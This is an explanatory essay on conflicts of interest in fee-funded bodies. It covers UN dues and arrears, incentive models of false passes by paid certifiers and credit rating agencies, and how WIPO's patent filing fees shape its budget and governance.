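# Fee-funded international bodies and conflicts of interest in paid certification

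## What is a fee-funded body, and from whom is it independent?

A fee-funded body is an organisation that gets most of its income from charges to the users or firms it serves or oversees. Some are international organisations. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks, expects income of 945 million Swiss francs for 2026 and 2027, and its *Results, Budget, Risk and Performance* puts the share from fee-paying services at about 96 per cent. Others are private companies that inspect ships, rate bonds or test household appliances, and their customers are the firms they judge. Many national medicines regulators also charge the companies whose drugs they review.

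Supporters argue that fees free a body from governments that pay late or attach conditions. Critics reply that fees make it dependent on its customers. Both can be right about the same body.

### Dues, gifts, levies and fees

States fund most international organisations. An assessed contribution is a compulsory payment by a member state, set by an agreed scale. The scale for the UN's regular budget is based on each state's share of the world economy, adjusted for low income per head and foreign debt. *Financing the United Nations* (Baumann and Haug, 2024) gives the maximum share as 22 per cent of the budget and the minimum as 0.001 per cent. In testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, Schaefer (2026) put total American dues for the regular and peacekeeping budgets at about $2.2 billion for 2026. The smallest contributors each owe less than $40,000 and have one vote in the General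 Assembly, the same as the United States.

A voluntary contribution is a gift, and the donor decides its size and timing. The organisation's governing body decides how to spend a core contribution. An earmarked contribution comes with a contract that names the project, place or partner. The UN Development Programme got about 90 per cent of its money as core funding in the 1970s. Baumann and Haug report that 83 per cent was earmarked by 2021. Donors need not be states. The Gates Foundation gave the World Health Organization $751 million in 2020 and 2021, more than any other donor except the United States.

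A general levy is a compulsory charge on an activity or a class of firms, due whether or not the payer has asked for anything. The Kyoto Protocol allowed developing countries to sell emission credits to richer ones, and 2 per cent of the proceeds went into a fund for adapting to climate change.

A fee, by contrast, pays for something the payer wants, such as a filing, an inspection or a certificate. A fee payer is usually waiting for a decision and so has something to bargain over, unlike a levy payer, who gets no decision in return. Franczak and Abrar (2026) make the same distinction between revenue-generating services, such as WIPO's, and targeted levies, such as the one that finances the IOPC Funds, which compensate victims of oil spills from tankers.

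National regulators often combine these funding sources. The Academy for Educational Development (2013) counted seven common ones, including government appropriations, a flat assessment on every company, yearly licence fees proportional to sales, and a charge for each filing to change a tariff, which is the only one of these four tied to a particular decision.

Fees provide a small share of the UN system's income. Tamonan (2026), in *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations*, used the system's own statistics for 2024, when its organisations received $68.3 billion. Voluntary contributions, nearly all earmarked, made up 68.4 per cent of that income, and assessed contributions made up about a fifth. "Revenue from other activities" (UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination, 2024), the category that includes fees, made up 7.8 per cent.

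Relying on fees does not by itself create a conflict of interest over judgments. The UN Office for Project Services gets all its income from payments for services, but it is a contractor that runs projects for governments and other UN bodies and does not certify anyone. It faces the risks of a contractor, and Baumann and Haug cite recent scandals there as a warning against too commercial an outlook. A more serious problem arises when customers pay a body to judge them.

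### The chain behind a certificate

Such verdicts usually come from a chain of organisations. For an electric kettle, the chain starts with a standard-setter, which writes down what a safe kettle must do. For household appliances this is normally the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose members are national committees. A certifier examines a firm, product or system and states whether it meets a standard. Here it tests a sample kettle and often visits the factory. The manufacturer is the certified firm, and prints the certifier's mark on the base of the kettle. An accreditor checks and licenses the certifiers. In Britain this is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. The relying parties act on the certificate without having paid for it. Here they are the shop that stocks the kettle, the company that insures the house and the person who uses the kettle.

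The manufacturer pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditor. The standard-setter sells copies of the standard to both. The system exists to keep the householder safe, but the householder pays for it only through the price of the kettle and has no contract with anyone who tested the product. The certificate is needed because the householder cannot tell a careful test from a careless one.

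Not every certification chain has a separate body at each level. One organisation may both write a standard and certify against it. An international body created by treaty normally has no accreditor above it, and only its member states and, sometimes, a court check its work.

### Two paymasters

Governments can withhold money from the UN, although the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* describes assessed dues as a legal obligation that a country accepts on joining. The same paper puts the American share of peacekeeping costs at 26.94 per cent and notes that Congress will pay no more than 25 per cent of the total. Under the UN Charter, a state loses its vote in the General Assembly only once it owes two full years' dues, so a large contributor can stay far behind for a long time without losing its vote.

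Withholding dues has produced results. Baumann and Haug recount that Congress decided on its own in 1974 that the United States would pay at most 25 per cent of the UN's regular budget, a ceiling later lowered to 22. Under American pressure in the 1980s, the General Assembly also began to settle budgets by consensus, although the Charter requires only a two-thirds majority. This gave the United States more say over the total.

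The UN's finances in 2026 show how much it depends on its members. At the start of July its controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said that cash for the regular budget would run out at the end of August unless members paid, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). He expected American arrears to reach about $1.8 billion by the end of the year if no more money came in. The Hitavada's *'UN risks going broke by Aug end'* (2026) attributed the withholding partly to ideology. The members had also written the financial rules, including a 75-year-old rule that required the UN to credit unspent budget money back to them even when it was unspent because they had never paid it. The General Assembly suspended that rule for four years, which Ramanathan compared to getting a damaged boat to the coast. The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*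 reported some relief, but in October India's delegation still counted unpaid dues of $1.46 billion to the regular budget and $4.1 billion to peacekeeping (Bhardwaj, 2026, *India flags UN financial crisis as budget arrears hit $1.46 billion*).

A body that lives on fees has much less of this problem, or none, but its payers can exit, meaning that they can move to another certifier, another jurisdiction or no oversight at all. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, asked economic regulators in 2021 what threatened their funding, and 57 answered. Those on the national budget feared that the government would cut their money or move it elsewhere, while those on fees named the finances of the operators they oversee or a fall in the sector's revenue. These answers report only worries, and the firms these regulators oversee mostly cannot choose another regulator, but they do show that the threats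 a regulator worries about depend on where its money comes from.

How much a body depends on its payers is largely a matter of how many it has. If a body with a yearly budget of 100 million francs has 10,000 customers who pay equal amounts, losing one costs it 10,000 francs, and its staff don't need to know who that customer was. If it has five such customers, losing one costs it 20 million francs, a fifth of its budget, which is close to the share of the UN's regular budget that the United States pays. The five-customer body is in one respect worse off than the UN, because a state in arrears still owes the money and may pay later, while a customer who has left owes nothing. Having many customers doesn't fully protect a body either, since 10,000 small customers can all leave together when a rival offers an easier test.

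Governments keep some power over fee-funded bodies. WIPO's member states, for example, still approve its budget. The OECD found that roughly half of fee-funded national regulators set their own fees, while many others must propose them to a parliament or a ministry. A government that can refuse a fee increase can still leave the body short of money, though more slowly than by cutting a grant. *The independence of regulatory authorities*, a study of European regulators, shows that formal independence does not always bring independence in practice, and that some regulators act independently with little legal protection.

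### Five facts about a fee

Whether a fee is likely to bend a judgment depends on its terms, and five facts about it are worth establishing before anything else.

1. Who pays? The number of payers matters, and so does what they want to hear. A house buyer who hires a surveyor also pays for a judgment, but wants to know about the damp.
2. Who chooses the certifier? A firm that picks its own can go certification shopping, which means choosing, among several certifiers, the one expected to give the most favourable result. If a government or a lottery makes the choice, shopping stops.
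3. Who sets the price? Competition may push the price below the cost of a proper inspection. A monopoly that sets its own price can overcharge, or spend the surplus on itself.
4. Does the income depend on the outcome? An outcome-dependent fee is one that the body receives, or receives more of, only if it says yes. The dependence can be indirect, as when the examination has a flat price but a yearly charge follows for everyone who passes.
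5. Can the payer leave? A threat to leave works only if there is somewhere to go, or if the firm can do business without the certificate.

The British driving test makes a useful contrast with the kettle, because in both cases the party under examination pays.

| | Kettle certificate | British driving test |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The manufacturer | The learner |
| Who chooses the examiner? | The manufacturer, among rival certifiers | The government agency that runs the test |
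| Who sets the price? | The certifier, under competition | The government |
| Does income depend on the outcome? | Often in part, through yearly charges after a pass | Only in reverse: a learner who fails pays again |
| Can the payer leave? | Yes, to another certifier | Only by giving up driving |

Hardly anyone thinks that the learner's fee buys a pass. The learner cannot pick a lenient examiner or take the test to a competitor, and a failure, if anything, brings the agency a second fee. So payment by the judged party becomes dangerous only when combined with the other terms, above all the freedom to choose a certifier and to leave for another. Even then, a certifier gains from a false pass only if the business it keeps is worth more than the expected cost of being found out.

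### What the body decides

The same fee can be harmless in one office and risky in another, depending on the kind of decision it pays for.

Registering a claim means recording that a certain person made it on a certain date. The registrar checks the claim's form and leaves others to judge its merits. WIPO plays roughly this role for international patent applications, and national and regional offices decide whether to grant the patent. Because a registrar has so little discretion, a payer has little opportunity to buy a favorable decision. Fees are more likely to tempt the registrar to charge high prices, seek more filings, and neglect people who file nothing.

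An examiner who decides whether to grant a right also decides whether the applicant's claim will bind other people. An applicant who is wrongly refused is angry at once, but competitors harmed by a wrong grant may not learn of it until years later, and must then pay lawyers to undo it. So even an office that charged no fees would hear complaints mostly from applicants.

A safety certification is a claim about the physical world that can be proved wrong, but the proof may come late. A badly insulated kettle can work for years before it fails, and the person it injures took no part in choosing or paying the certifier.

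A licence permits somebody to do what would otherwise be unlawful, such as opening a mine. If it is wrongly granted, the harm can fall on people who never bought anything or relied on the licence. The licensor often also collects annual fees or royalties for as long as the activity continues, so refusing a licence costs it a stream of income, whereas a registrar would lose a single payment. However, a licensor can usually attach conditions to the activity and revoke the licence, while a private certifier can place conditions on and withdraw only its own mark.

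### Capture

The OECD (2016) compares regulators to referees, who must act impartially and without conflicts of interest. A body is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees instead of the public it was set up to serve. Capture does not require bribery or bad faith. Staff who spend their days with applicants, and whose salaries rise with the number of applications, may sincerely come to see quick approval as good service. Some writers use the term more broadly. The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence*, for example, lists politicians, governments and consumers among those with reason to capture a regulator. The narrower sense is more useful here because it distinguishes government pressure from pressure by payers.

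A bad decision alone is not evidence of capture, because inspectors also make honest errors, for instance when the best available test misses a hairline crack. Honest errors fail some sound products and pass some faulty ones, and they are no more frequent when the customer is large. Inspectors change the test once they learn of its fault. Under capture, errors tend to favour the paying customer and continue after they are discovered.

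Lack of resources is harder to distinguish from capture. Six honest inspectors with a hundred factories to visit will miss a great deal. If applications are also approved automatically when nobody has examined them by a deadline, the inspectors' mistakes will tend to favour applicants, as a captured body's would. The Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation's *Funding* sets two separate conditions on any source of money, that it be sufficient and that it not distort the regulator's decisions. Fees may bring in enough money and still distort those decisions.

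Giving a body more money can help show whether it is underfunded or captured by the firms it inspects. An honest but poor inspectorate that can hire more people should find more faults, while a captured one will hire them and find about as many as before. The test is imperfect because firms can lobby to keep fees low and so cause the shortage themselves. Better evidence comes from comparing the same inspectors' findings when someone else pays them, or from a second inspection of the same product by someone with nothing to gain from the result.

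## When does a paid certifier gain by passing what should fail?

Suppose a certifier's test shows that a kettle has poor insulation. The certifier can refuse the certificate and perhaps lose the manufacturer to a rival, or it can issue a false pass and hope that nobody finds out. A false pass is a certificate for something that the certifier knows or strongly suspects does not meet the standard. Economists who study paid certification mostly assume that a certifier compares what each choice would earn. This assumption oversimplifies the psychology, but it shows which features of a fee arrangement create a temptation to issue false passes, and roughly how strong that temptation is.

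### The condition

In an invented example, the manufacturer's future business is worth 8 million francs to the certifier, after the cost of the work. If the certifier fails the kettle, the manufacturer has a 40 per cent chance of staying, so the business is worth 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 million on average. If the certifier passes it, the chance is 90 per cent and the business is worth 7.2 million. The false pass is therefore worth 4 million more on average.

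Passing the kettle also carries a risk. Say there is a 5 per cent chance that the fault comes to light and people trace it to the certifier, which would then lose 50 million in other clients, fines and damages. The expected cost is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 million, so the certifier gains 1.5 million on average by passing the kettle.

In general, a false pass pays when

k × V > q × L

where k is the added chance of keeping the client (0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 here), V is the value of that client's future fees, q is the chance of exposure and L is the loss on exposure. In the example, a false pass stops paying once the chance of exposure rises above 8 per cent, or the loss above 80 million. The person who might get an electric shock affects the sum only through q and L, that is, only so far as the injury comes back to the certifier.

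### One term at a time

Each row below changes one thing in the invented example and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Gain from a false pass (millions) | Expected cost (millions) | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 2.5 | Yes |
| The client supplies a fifth of the certifier's income | 80.0 | 2.5 | Yes |
| The certifier earns an extra 2 million only if the kettle passes | 6.0 | 2.5 | Yes |
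| A lottery assigns the certifier | 0 | 2.5 | No |
| A court would add 40 million in damages | 4.0 | 4.5 | No |
| The loss arrives 15 years later | 4.0 | 0.9 | Yes |
| The chance of exposure is 1 per cent | 4.0 | 0.5 | Yes |

A false pass is hardest to deter when the client is large. Suppose the certifier's whole business is worth 800 million, of which an ordinary client supplies 1 per cent and the large client a fifth, or 160 million. The certifier can lose at most 800 million, so a 5 per cent chance of exposure means an expected loss of at most 40 million, half the 80 million that the false pass brings in. Even if exposure meant ruin, its probability would have to be about one in ten to deter a false pass for the large client, compared with one in 200 for an ordinary client.

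A fee that depends on the outcome adds an immediate payment to the left side of the condition. Unlike future fees, this payment tempts the certifier even when the client will never come back.

Random assignment changes k. If a lottery picks next year's certifier, this year's verdict has no effect on who gets the work. The gain then disappears however unlikely exposure is, provided the client has no other way to reward leniency, such as a consulting contract. An experiment with factory auditors in India tested random assignment. A lottery also doesn't give certifiers a reason to work hard, because a certifier that earns the same for a careful test and a careless one saves money on the careless one.

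Liability raises L, but only up to what the certifier and its insurer can pay, and only if somebody discovers the fault and proves it in court. Much of the theory concerns credit rating agencies, companies such as Moody's that grade bonds by the risk that the borrower, known as the issuer, will default. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, note that American agencies were immune from one liability provision of securities law and won most other cases by arguing that ratings are free speech. Under very heavy liability, a certifier that pays for every wrong pass but nothing for a wrong refusal will refuse sound products whenever it is in doubt.

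When harm is slow to appear, the loss is worth less today. At an interest rate of 7 per cent, 50 million francs due in 15 years is worth about 18 million now. Invisible harm lowers q, and so does harm that people can see but cannot trace, because an accident does not by itself reveal whether the certifier lied or made an honest mistake. Bolton and colleagues' model assumes that investors can always tell, after a default, whether the agency lied, though they call this assumption somewhat extreme.

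### When reputation is enough

Rating agencies have long argued that L is so large that the rest hardly matters, since nobody would pay for ratings that investors did not believe. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) model this argument with a single agency. Investors do not know whether the agency always tells the truth or lies when lying is profitable, and its reputation is the probability they assign to it always telling the truth. A project with a low rating does not go ahead and yields no fee, so the agency immediately loses the fee if it rates a bad project honestly.

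They find that reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. The agency could lose this other income if a lie comes out, but lying does not increase it. In the terms used above, this other income raises L and does not change V. When complex products become a major source of income, any agency that is free to lie is too lax at least some of the time, and once its reputation is good enough it inflates every time. A better reputation lets it charge more for a good rating, so it also earns more by selling a false one. An agency may therefore spend years earning trust and then use that trust to sell false ratings.

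Cole and Cooley's *Rating Agencies* (2014) concludes more favourably that reputation ensures ratings reflect sound assessments, even though issuers pay for them. The disagreement comes largely from the models' different assumptions about fees, information and time. Jeon and Lovo's survey, *Credit Rating Industry* (2013), draws four conditions for honesty from the wider literature. The fee for a high rating must not be far above the fee for a low one, the agency's own information must not be wrong too often, and its need to build a reputation must not be too urgent. Finally, issuers who know the quality of their own projects must not already regard the agency as too honest.

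The last condition arises because issuers choose the agency. Those with weak projects avoid an agency known to be strict. Because issuers know their own projects, they can also tell better than investors when an agency has passed something it should have failed. An agency can therefore become known among its clients as lenient while investors still think well of it. For a certifier in that position, a false pass that only clients notice attracts business.

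The condition about wrong information comes from Mariano, who warned in a VoxEU column that caring about reputation is different from caring about reliable ratings. In her model, an agency that doubts its own findings does best to give the rating most likely to match the outcome. If nearly everyone expects a project to succeed, such an agency passes it and ignores its own contrary evidence. This can happen without pressure from a client, and randomly assigning agencies to clients would not prevent it.

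Reputation also restrains a certifier less when the law requires a certificate. Jeon and Lovo describe a rival view of rating agencies, associated with the law professor Frank Partnoy, in which the agencies sell "regulatory licences". Banks and funds need highly rated bonds to satisfy their own regulators, so issuers keep buying ratings even if investors have stopped believing them. An agency then loses much less if it is exposed. A legal requirement thus has opposite effects on a certifier. It lowers k because clients can't do without a certificate, but it also lowers L because it protects the certifier's income after a scandal.

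### Trusting buyers and booms

A false certificate is worth paying for only if somebody believes it, and Bolton and colleagues build their model on this point. In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only a bad one may default. The agency announces its fee, runs an imperfect test and shows the issuer the rating it proposes to publish. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, and no issuer wants a bad rating published, so the agency earns its fee only if it proposes a good one.

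The agency lies after an unfavourable test if the fee is larger than the expected cost to its reputation. That cost is the chance that the test was right, times the chance that a bad investment defaults, times the future profits the agency would lose. With invented values of 0.8, 0.25 and 20 million, the cost is 4 million, and the agency lies for any higher fee.

The most an agency can charge for a rating depends on the buyers. Sophisticated buyers understand the agency's incentives and ignore a good rating when they know the agency profits from giving one regardless of quality. Trusting buyers take ratings at face value, and the more of them there are, the more an issuer will pay for an inflated rating. Even a capable buyer may be trusting. A pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on returns has little reason to check ratings, and investment rules may require only a high rating.

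A certifier is more tempted to pass what should fail during a boom, because more buyers are trusting, which raises the fee, and fewer investments default, which lowers the chance of exposure. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro also let the value of reputation vary with fees, default risk and expectations about the future. In Bolton and colleagues' model, a more accurate test can either reduce or increase the temptation, because it makes a lie easier to catch but also makes the rating more valuable to trusting buyers.

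### Honest certifiers can mislead too

Certificates can mislead even when no certifier gives a false pass. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) assumes that every agency honestly reports its best estimate. The estimates are right on average but noisy, and the issuer picks which estimate buyers see.

An invented example shows how large the resulting bias can be. A bond is worth 100, and each agency independently estimates 90 or 110 with equal probability. A single estimate averages 100. If the issuer collects two and shows only the higher, buyers see 110 three times out of four, and the average is 105. With three agencies it is 107.5. If the bond is more complex, so that each estimate is 70 or 130, the higher of two averages 115. Skreta and Veldkamp use this mechanism to explain why issuers could pay for ratings for decades before the ratings became inflated.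 While products were simple, the agencies largely agreed, so issuers had little to gain by shopping for a higher rating.

The result depends on buyers not allowing for the selection. A buyer who knew that the issuer had collected three estimates and shown only one could discount the one shown. The result also depends on the issuer's right to conceal ratings, so a rule that every rating be published would remove the bias even if the agencies became no more honest.

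Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a monopoly certifier in markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. The certifier can find out the quality and chooses in advance how much to reveal. Lizzeri showed that in a class of such markets, the certifier earns most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and that it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

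The kettle example again shows why. Suppose the kettles' value to a buyer ranges evenly from 0 to 100 francs. The certifier sets a standard so low that every kettle meets it, and charges just under 50 francs per kettle for its mark. Buyers assume that a kettle without the mark is worthless, so every manufacturer pays. The mark is truthful, but because every kettle has it, buyers learn nothing about a kettle's quality from it. They therefore value a marked kettle at the average, 50 francs, and nearly all of that goes to the certifier.

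The example is extreme because the certifier can commit itself to a rule, buyers draw the worst conclusion from a missing mark, and the quality of the kettles is already fixed. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that when sellers can choose quality, a certifier raises it, though not to the level sellers would provide if buyers could see everything. Real certifiers also often reveal little. Harbaugh and Rasmusen point out in *Coarse Grades* that testing companies such as Underwriters Laboratories typically keep exact results confidential and publish only that a product passed. The American government's voluntary Energy Star label likewise shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its expected energy use and cost.

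### Is competition or monopoly safer?

Competition raises k because a disappointed client can go to another certifier. It also reduces profits, which lowers both V and L, since both consist largely of future profit. A bribe or a lucrative side contract does not shrink in the same way, so a certifier on thin margins has less to lose by taking one. Jeon and Lovo credit this argument to the economist Roland Strausz.

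Bolton and colleagues compared having one rating agency with having two. If the agencies are honest, one is better. Two could give buyers more information, but the issuer shows the favourable rating and hides the other, so trusting buyers overpay. If the agencies inflate ratings, two are no better than one. Two are better only when they would be honest and a single agency would not, which can happen only if trusting buyers are few. Even that exception disappears in a two-period version of the model, where an agency that loses its reputation loses the next period's profit. Lying then earns the same profit in the first period that exposure would forfeit in the second. Whether there are one or two agencies, the decision to lie therefore depends only on how much they value future profit relative to present profit.

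This result supports monopoly less than it seems to. In the same model, a single agency earns more from each inflated rating because no rival holds down its fee, and it may stay honest only because it also has more to lose. If a regulator required issuers to buy ratings from both agencies, both would tell the truth and investors would get all the available information. The damage in the model comes from issuers' freedom to choose and conceal ratings, and either a monopoly or compulsory purchase from both agencies would prevent this shopping. Bolton and colleagues also consider combining payment in advance with publication of every rating. That removes the reward for lying and the opportunity to shop, but an agency that has already been paid may neglect its tests, so they conclude that somebody must oversee its methods.

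Lizzeri makes the best theoretical case for competition between certifiers, arguing that it can lead to full disclosure in markets where a monopolist would reveal almost nothing. Entry by a new certifier can also raise standards in practice. Jeon and Lovo cite a study of insurance ratings which found that Standard & Poor's applied stricter standards than A. M. Best when it entered a market that Best had covered alone.

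But newcomers have trouble proving that they are better. Jeon and Lovo model a new rating agency that must build a reputation before its money runs out. When it correctly gives a project a bad rating, the project does not go ahead, so no default can show that the agency was right. It can build a record only on the projects it passes. An honest newcomer may therefore fail, which leaves the incumbent with little to fear from its own mistakes.

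When a certifier has a monopoly, manufacturers can't shop for an easier one, but they can still bargain over fees and rules. Competing manufacturers can jointly ask for an easier standard, which the monopolist then applies honestly to all of them. If the whole industry can move abroad or do without certificates, its collective threat to leave may be stronger than any one client's. A monopolist can also overcharge, and it can adopt a low standard because that is most profitable, as in Lizzeri's model.

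Jeon and Lovo found no clear verdict in the literature for either monopoly or competition among certifiers. The models suggest that when a certificate is compulsory and a public authority sets the price and the standard, a single certifier, or several that clients cannot choose among, removes the main temptation with few drawbacks. When the certificate is voluntary, monopoly appears to help less, because clients can still leave and buyers lose any extra information competition would have produced.

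### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat the certifier as a single calculating person. In a company, the manager who keeps a client may earn a bonus this year, while the loss from exposure falls on shareholders or on whoever holds the job later. A false pass can therefore benefit the manager even when the company stands to lose heavily from it. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro include competition to hire analysts, but a model with a labour market may still not capture what an inspector wants from a career.

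An inspector may want a job with a client, since clients often pay better and know the inspector's work. Random assignment stops the certifying company's income from depending on the verdict, but the inspector's job prospects may still depend on it. Hoping for such a job can also make an inspector stricter, if clients prefer to hire people known for rigour.

Professional norms encourage honesty. Many engineers would refuse to sign for a dangerous boiler however much money they stood to make, out of conscience or because they could lose their licence. The condition therefore measures how tempted a certifier is, and a tempted certifier may still refuse. Norms probably help least when the standard is vague, because an inspector can then approve a doubtful product without feeling dishonest.

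In the models, the certifier also tends to have its own test, whose accuracy does not depend on the client's goodwill. In practice, certifiers often rely on clients for drawings, records and access to staff. A client that fears a harsh verdict can answer only the questions it is asked, or supply misleading data. A certifier may then overlook small faults so that the client keeps disclosing large ones. This can be a sensible bargain, but outsiders, and perhaps the certifier itself, will find it hard to distinguish from capture.

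## What have filing fees done to the governance of WIPO?

WIPO depends on its customers' fees but does little judging of those customers, so it would earn almost nothing from a false pass of the kind just described. The fees matter more for its politics, because they affect how much power its 194 member states keep over it and whose interests its staff serve.

Three filing systems bring in nearly all of WIPO's income. Under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), an inventor can file one application that has the effect of a filing in every member country. The Madrid system offers a similar service for trademarks, and the Hague system for designs, such as the shape of a chair.

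### What an applicant pays

A patent applicant usually files at their home patent office and pays three fees there. That office keeps the transmittal fee for checking the papers and sending them on. The search fee goes to a patent office that looks for similar earlier inventions and gives a first opinion. The international filing fee goes to WIPO, which checks that the application is in the right form, publishes it and forwards it to the countries where the applicant wants a patent. About two and a half years after first filing, the applicant must start paying those countries' patent offices, which examine the invention and decide whether to grant a patent.

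WIPO's *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27* lists a basic filing fee of 1,330 francs, plus 15 francs for each page over 30. Applicants who file electronically get a discount. For PDFs, which make up two thirds of applications, the discount is 200 francs, so a 50-page application costs 1,330 + 300 − 200 = 1,430 francs. The search fee can be higher than that, and lawyers, translators and national offices usually cost far more. Because WIPO's fee is a small part of the cost of protection abroad, it is likely to lead few applicants to leave the system and file directly in each country.

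In the Madrid and Hague systems, WIPO collects the applicant's fees, keeps a basic fee and passes on a further fee to each country the applicant has named. Those countries' offices can still refuse protection in their own territory. In 2024 WIPO's share averaged 818 francs for each trademark registration or renewal and 566 francs for each design.

WIPO expects income of 945 million francs in 2026 and 2027, including 717.7 million (76 per cent) from the PCT, 168.3 million from the Madrid system and 17.1 million from the Hague system. Member states' assessed contributions make up 35.2 million, or 3.7 per cent.

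The member states set the fees through an assembly for each treaty. The PCT's fee schedule is part of the treaty's regulations, which its assembly can amend by three quarters of the votes cast, so WIPO's staff cannot raise the fees on their own. Under the treaty, fees should normally cover the cost of running the system, and member states must make up any deficit.

Member states have kept the basic PCT fee at 1,330 francs since July 2008. WIPO reports that the average cost of processing an application fell from 694 francs in 2016 and 2017 to 555 francs in 2022 and 2023. The PCT brought in about 1,360 francs per application in 2024, so applicants pay more than twice what the service costs. The difference works like a small tax on international patenting, and many of WIPO's budget disputes are about how to spend it.

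### How the patent surplus pays for everything else

The countries that join a treaty form a union with its own assembly and accounts. WIPO credits each union with the fees from its system and charges it the direct costs of running that system. Member states' dues go to a group of older treaties that have no filing fees, including the main conventions on patents, trademarks and copyright.

That leaves work that belongs to no single union, such as most training for developing countries, and the administration behind it. These common costs come to 280.9 million francs. WIPO divides them among the unions according to "capacity to pay", which is a union's income minus its direct costs. A union has to contribute only if its reserves are above their target. For 2026 and 2027, the PCT has 363.0 million francs left after its direct costs and Madrid has 29.1 million. The PCT's share of that total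 is 92.6 per cent, so it pays 260.0 million of the common costs and Madrid pays 20.8 million.

| Union (millions of francs) | Income | Direct costs | Share of common costs | Result after accounting adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCT | 719.7 | 356.6 | 260.0 | +66.6 |
| Madrid | 171.2 | 142.1 | 20.8 | −1.4 |
| Hague | 17.4 | 37.2 | 0 | −22.0 |
| Lisbon | 0.6 | 3.7 | 0 | −3.3 |
| Treaties financed by dues | 36.2 | 64.7 | 0 | −32.4 |
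| Total | 945.0 | 604.3 | 280.9 | +7.6 |

Patent applicants thus support the other unions both by paying most of the common costs and through the PCT's surplus, which offsets those unions' deficits. Even for the treaties funded directly by states, state contributions cover only slightly more than half the cost.

The reserves protect WIPO against a fall in filings. The target is 232.8 million francs, a little more than six months' spending. It is the sum of separate targets for each union, set at 50 per cent of two years' spending for the treaties financed by dues, 25 per cent for the PCT and Madrid, and 15 per cent for Hague. Lisbon has no target. With the members' approval, WIPO has also used reserves above the target for one-off projects such as buildings and computer systems.

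### Do fees free WIPO from governments?

Filing fees free WIPO from the threat of unpaid dues. In July 2025 member states owed it about 10.2 million francs, according to WIPO's *General Report* (2025). That is more than half of one year's contributions, but only about 2 per cent of a year's income. The United States owes only 1.14 million francs a year, or 0.24 per cent of WIPO's income, so WIPO would lose very little if the United States stopped paying.

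In 2017 the Secretariat, WIPO's permanent staff, even offered to cut every state's contribution by 10 per cent. Saez (2017), in *WIPO Proposes 10 Percent Cut In Governments' Annual Contributions*, reported that Indonesia (for the Asia and Pacific countries), the United States and Pakistan asked why and wanted time to consider it. The cut evidently never took effect, because contributions are now higher than it would have made them, and Director General Daren Tang told the budget committee in May 2025 that WIPO had not raised them in over 25 years (WIPO, *Report*, 2025).

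Member states still choose the Director General, negotiate the treaties, set the fees and approve the budget, and none of these powers depends on paying. WIPO's rules allow them to vote on the budget. In opening statements collected by Flynn and Deady, however, Japan, Spain, Canada and Switzerland all urged agreement by consensus at the July 2025 Assemblies, the members' yearly meetings. Under consensus, any one of 194 governments can hold up a budget to which it contributes almost nothing.

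Governments have used this power. Managing IP's *WIPO General Assemblies fail to agree budget* describes how the 2013 Assemblies ended without a budget, and delegates had to return for an extra session in December. Delay does less damage at WIPO than at most UN bodies, because when members miss the deadline, the treaties let spending continue at the previous level and applicants keep paying their fees. A government that blocks the budget can therefore stop new plans but cannot easily cut off the organisation's funding.

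Members have less control over spending within an approved budget. The Director General may move money into a department up to 5 per cent of that department's allocation or 1 per cent of the whole budget, whichever is greater. By January 2025, such transfers in the 2024 and 2025 budget totalled 64.4 million francs, or 7.5 per cent of the budget. WIPO also now presents its budget in eight broad sectors instead of 31 programmes. Izquierdo reports in *No Breakthroughs at WIPO* that China, Brazil and Canada asked for more detail on the transfers, and that the Secretariat defended the new format and offered further talks. As a smaller concession to members, the Secretariat must add brief notes explaining transfers between sectors, according to WIPO's *List of Decisions Adopted by the Program and Budget Committee* (2025).

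### Three American objections

The 2026/27 budget shows how much a large state can achieve under these rules. In June 2025 the budget committee could not settle three American proposals and sent them to the Assemblies. The United States wanted to lower the income estimates and the budget of the Lisbon system, remove a new development fund, and delete every reference to the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets UN members adopted for 2030.

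The Lisbon system protects the names of products tied to a place, such as tequila. The United States mostly protects such names as trademarks, and its food producers treat some of them as ordinary words. In 2015, 28 Lisbon members extended the system through a new treaty, the Geneva Act, without the agreement of WIPO's other members. Saez reports that the United States has since argued that successful unions such as the PCT and Madrid should not cover Lisbon's chronic deficit.

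In the latest dispute, the Lisbon registry expected 80 applications a year, an estimate that the United States called "inflated", according to South Centre's *Building Up a Balanced Global Intellectual Property System* (2025). WIPO's Chief Economist forecast 65 for 2026 and 69 for 2027, a difference of 26 applications over the two years. At 1,000 francs each, those applications were worth 26,000 francs in a spending plan of 885 million. The Hague system's expected deficit is almost seven times Lisbon's, so the United States probably objects more to the Lisbon system itself than to the cost of supporting it.

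Izquierdo reports that Brazil, France and Egypt defended the current arrangement as useful for development. The committee postponed the wider question of how to divide income and costs among the unions, which was on its agenda again in June 2026.

The development fund was also small. It was meant to continue an earlier scheme of local projects, and the approved budget gives the programme that replaced it 3.1 million francs. The United States called the fund "an inappropriate expansion" of WIPO's development work without oversight by member states. The Assemblies renamed the fund a programme, told the Secretariat to draw up criteria for choosing projects and asked for full reports on them, then approved the budget.

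The American delegation told the budget committee that the development goals amounted to "soft global governance" at odds with American sovereignty. It also argued that WIPO's mandate was only to promote the protection of intellectual property. Most countries that spoke on the subject disagreed, including Japan and Britain, where many applicants are based. The references to the goals stayed in the budget, which also has an annex on WIPO's contribution to them.

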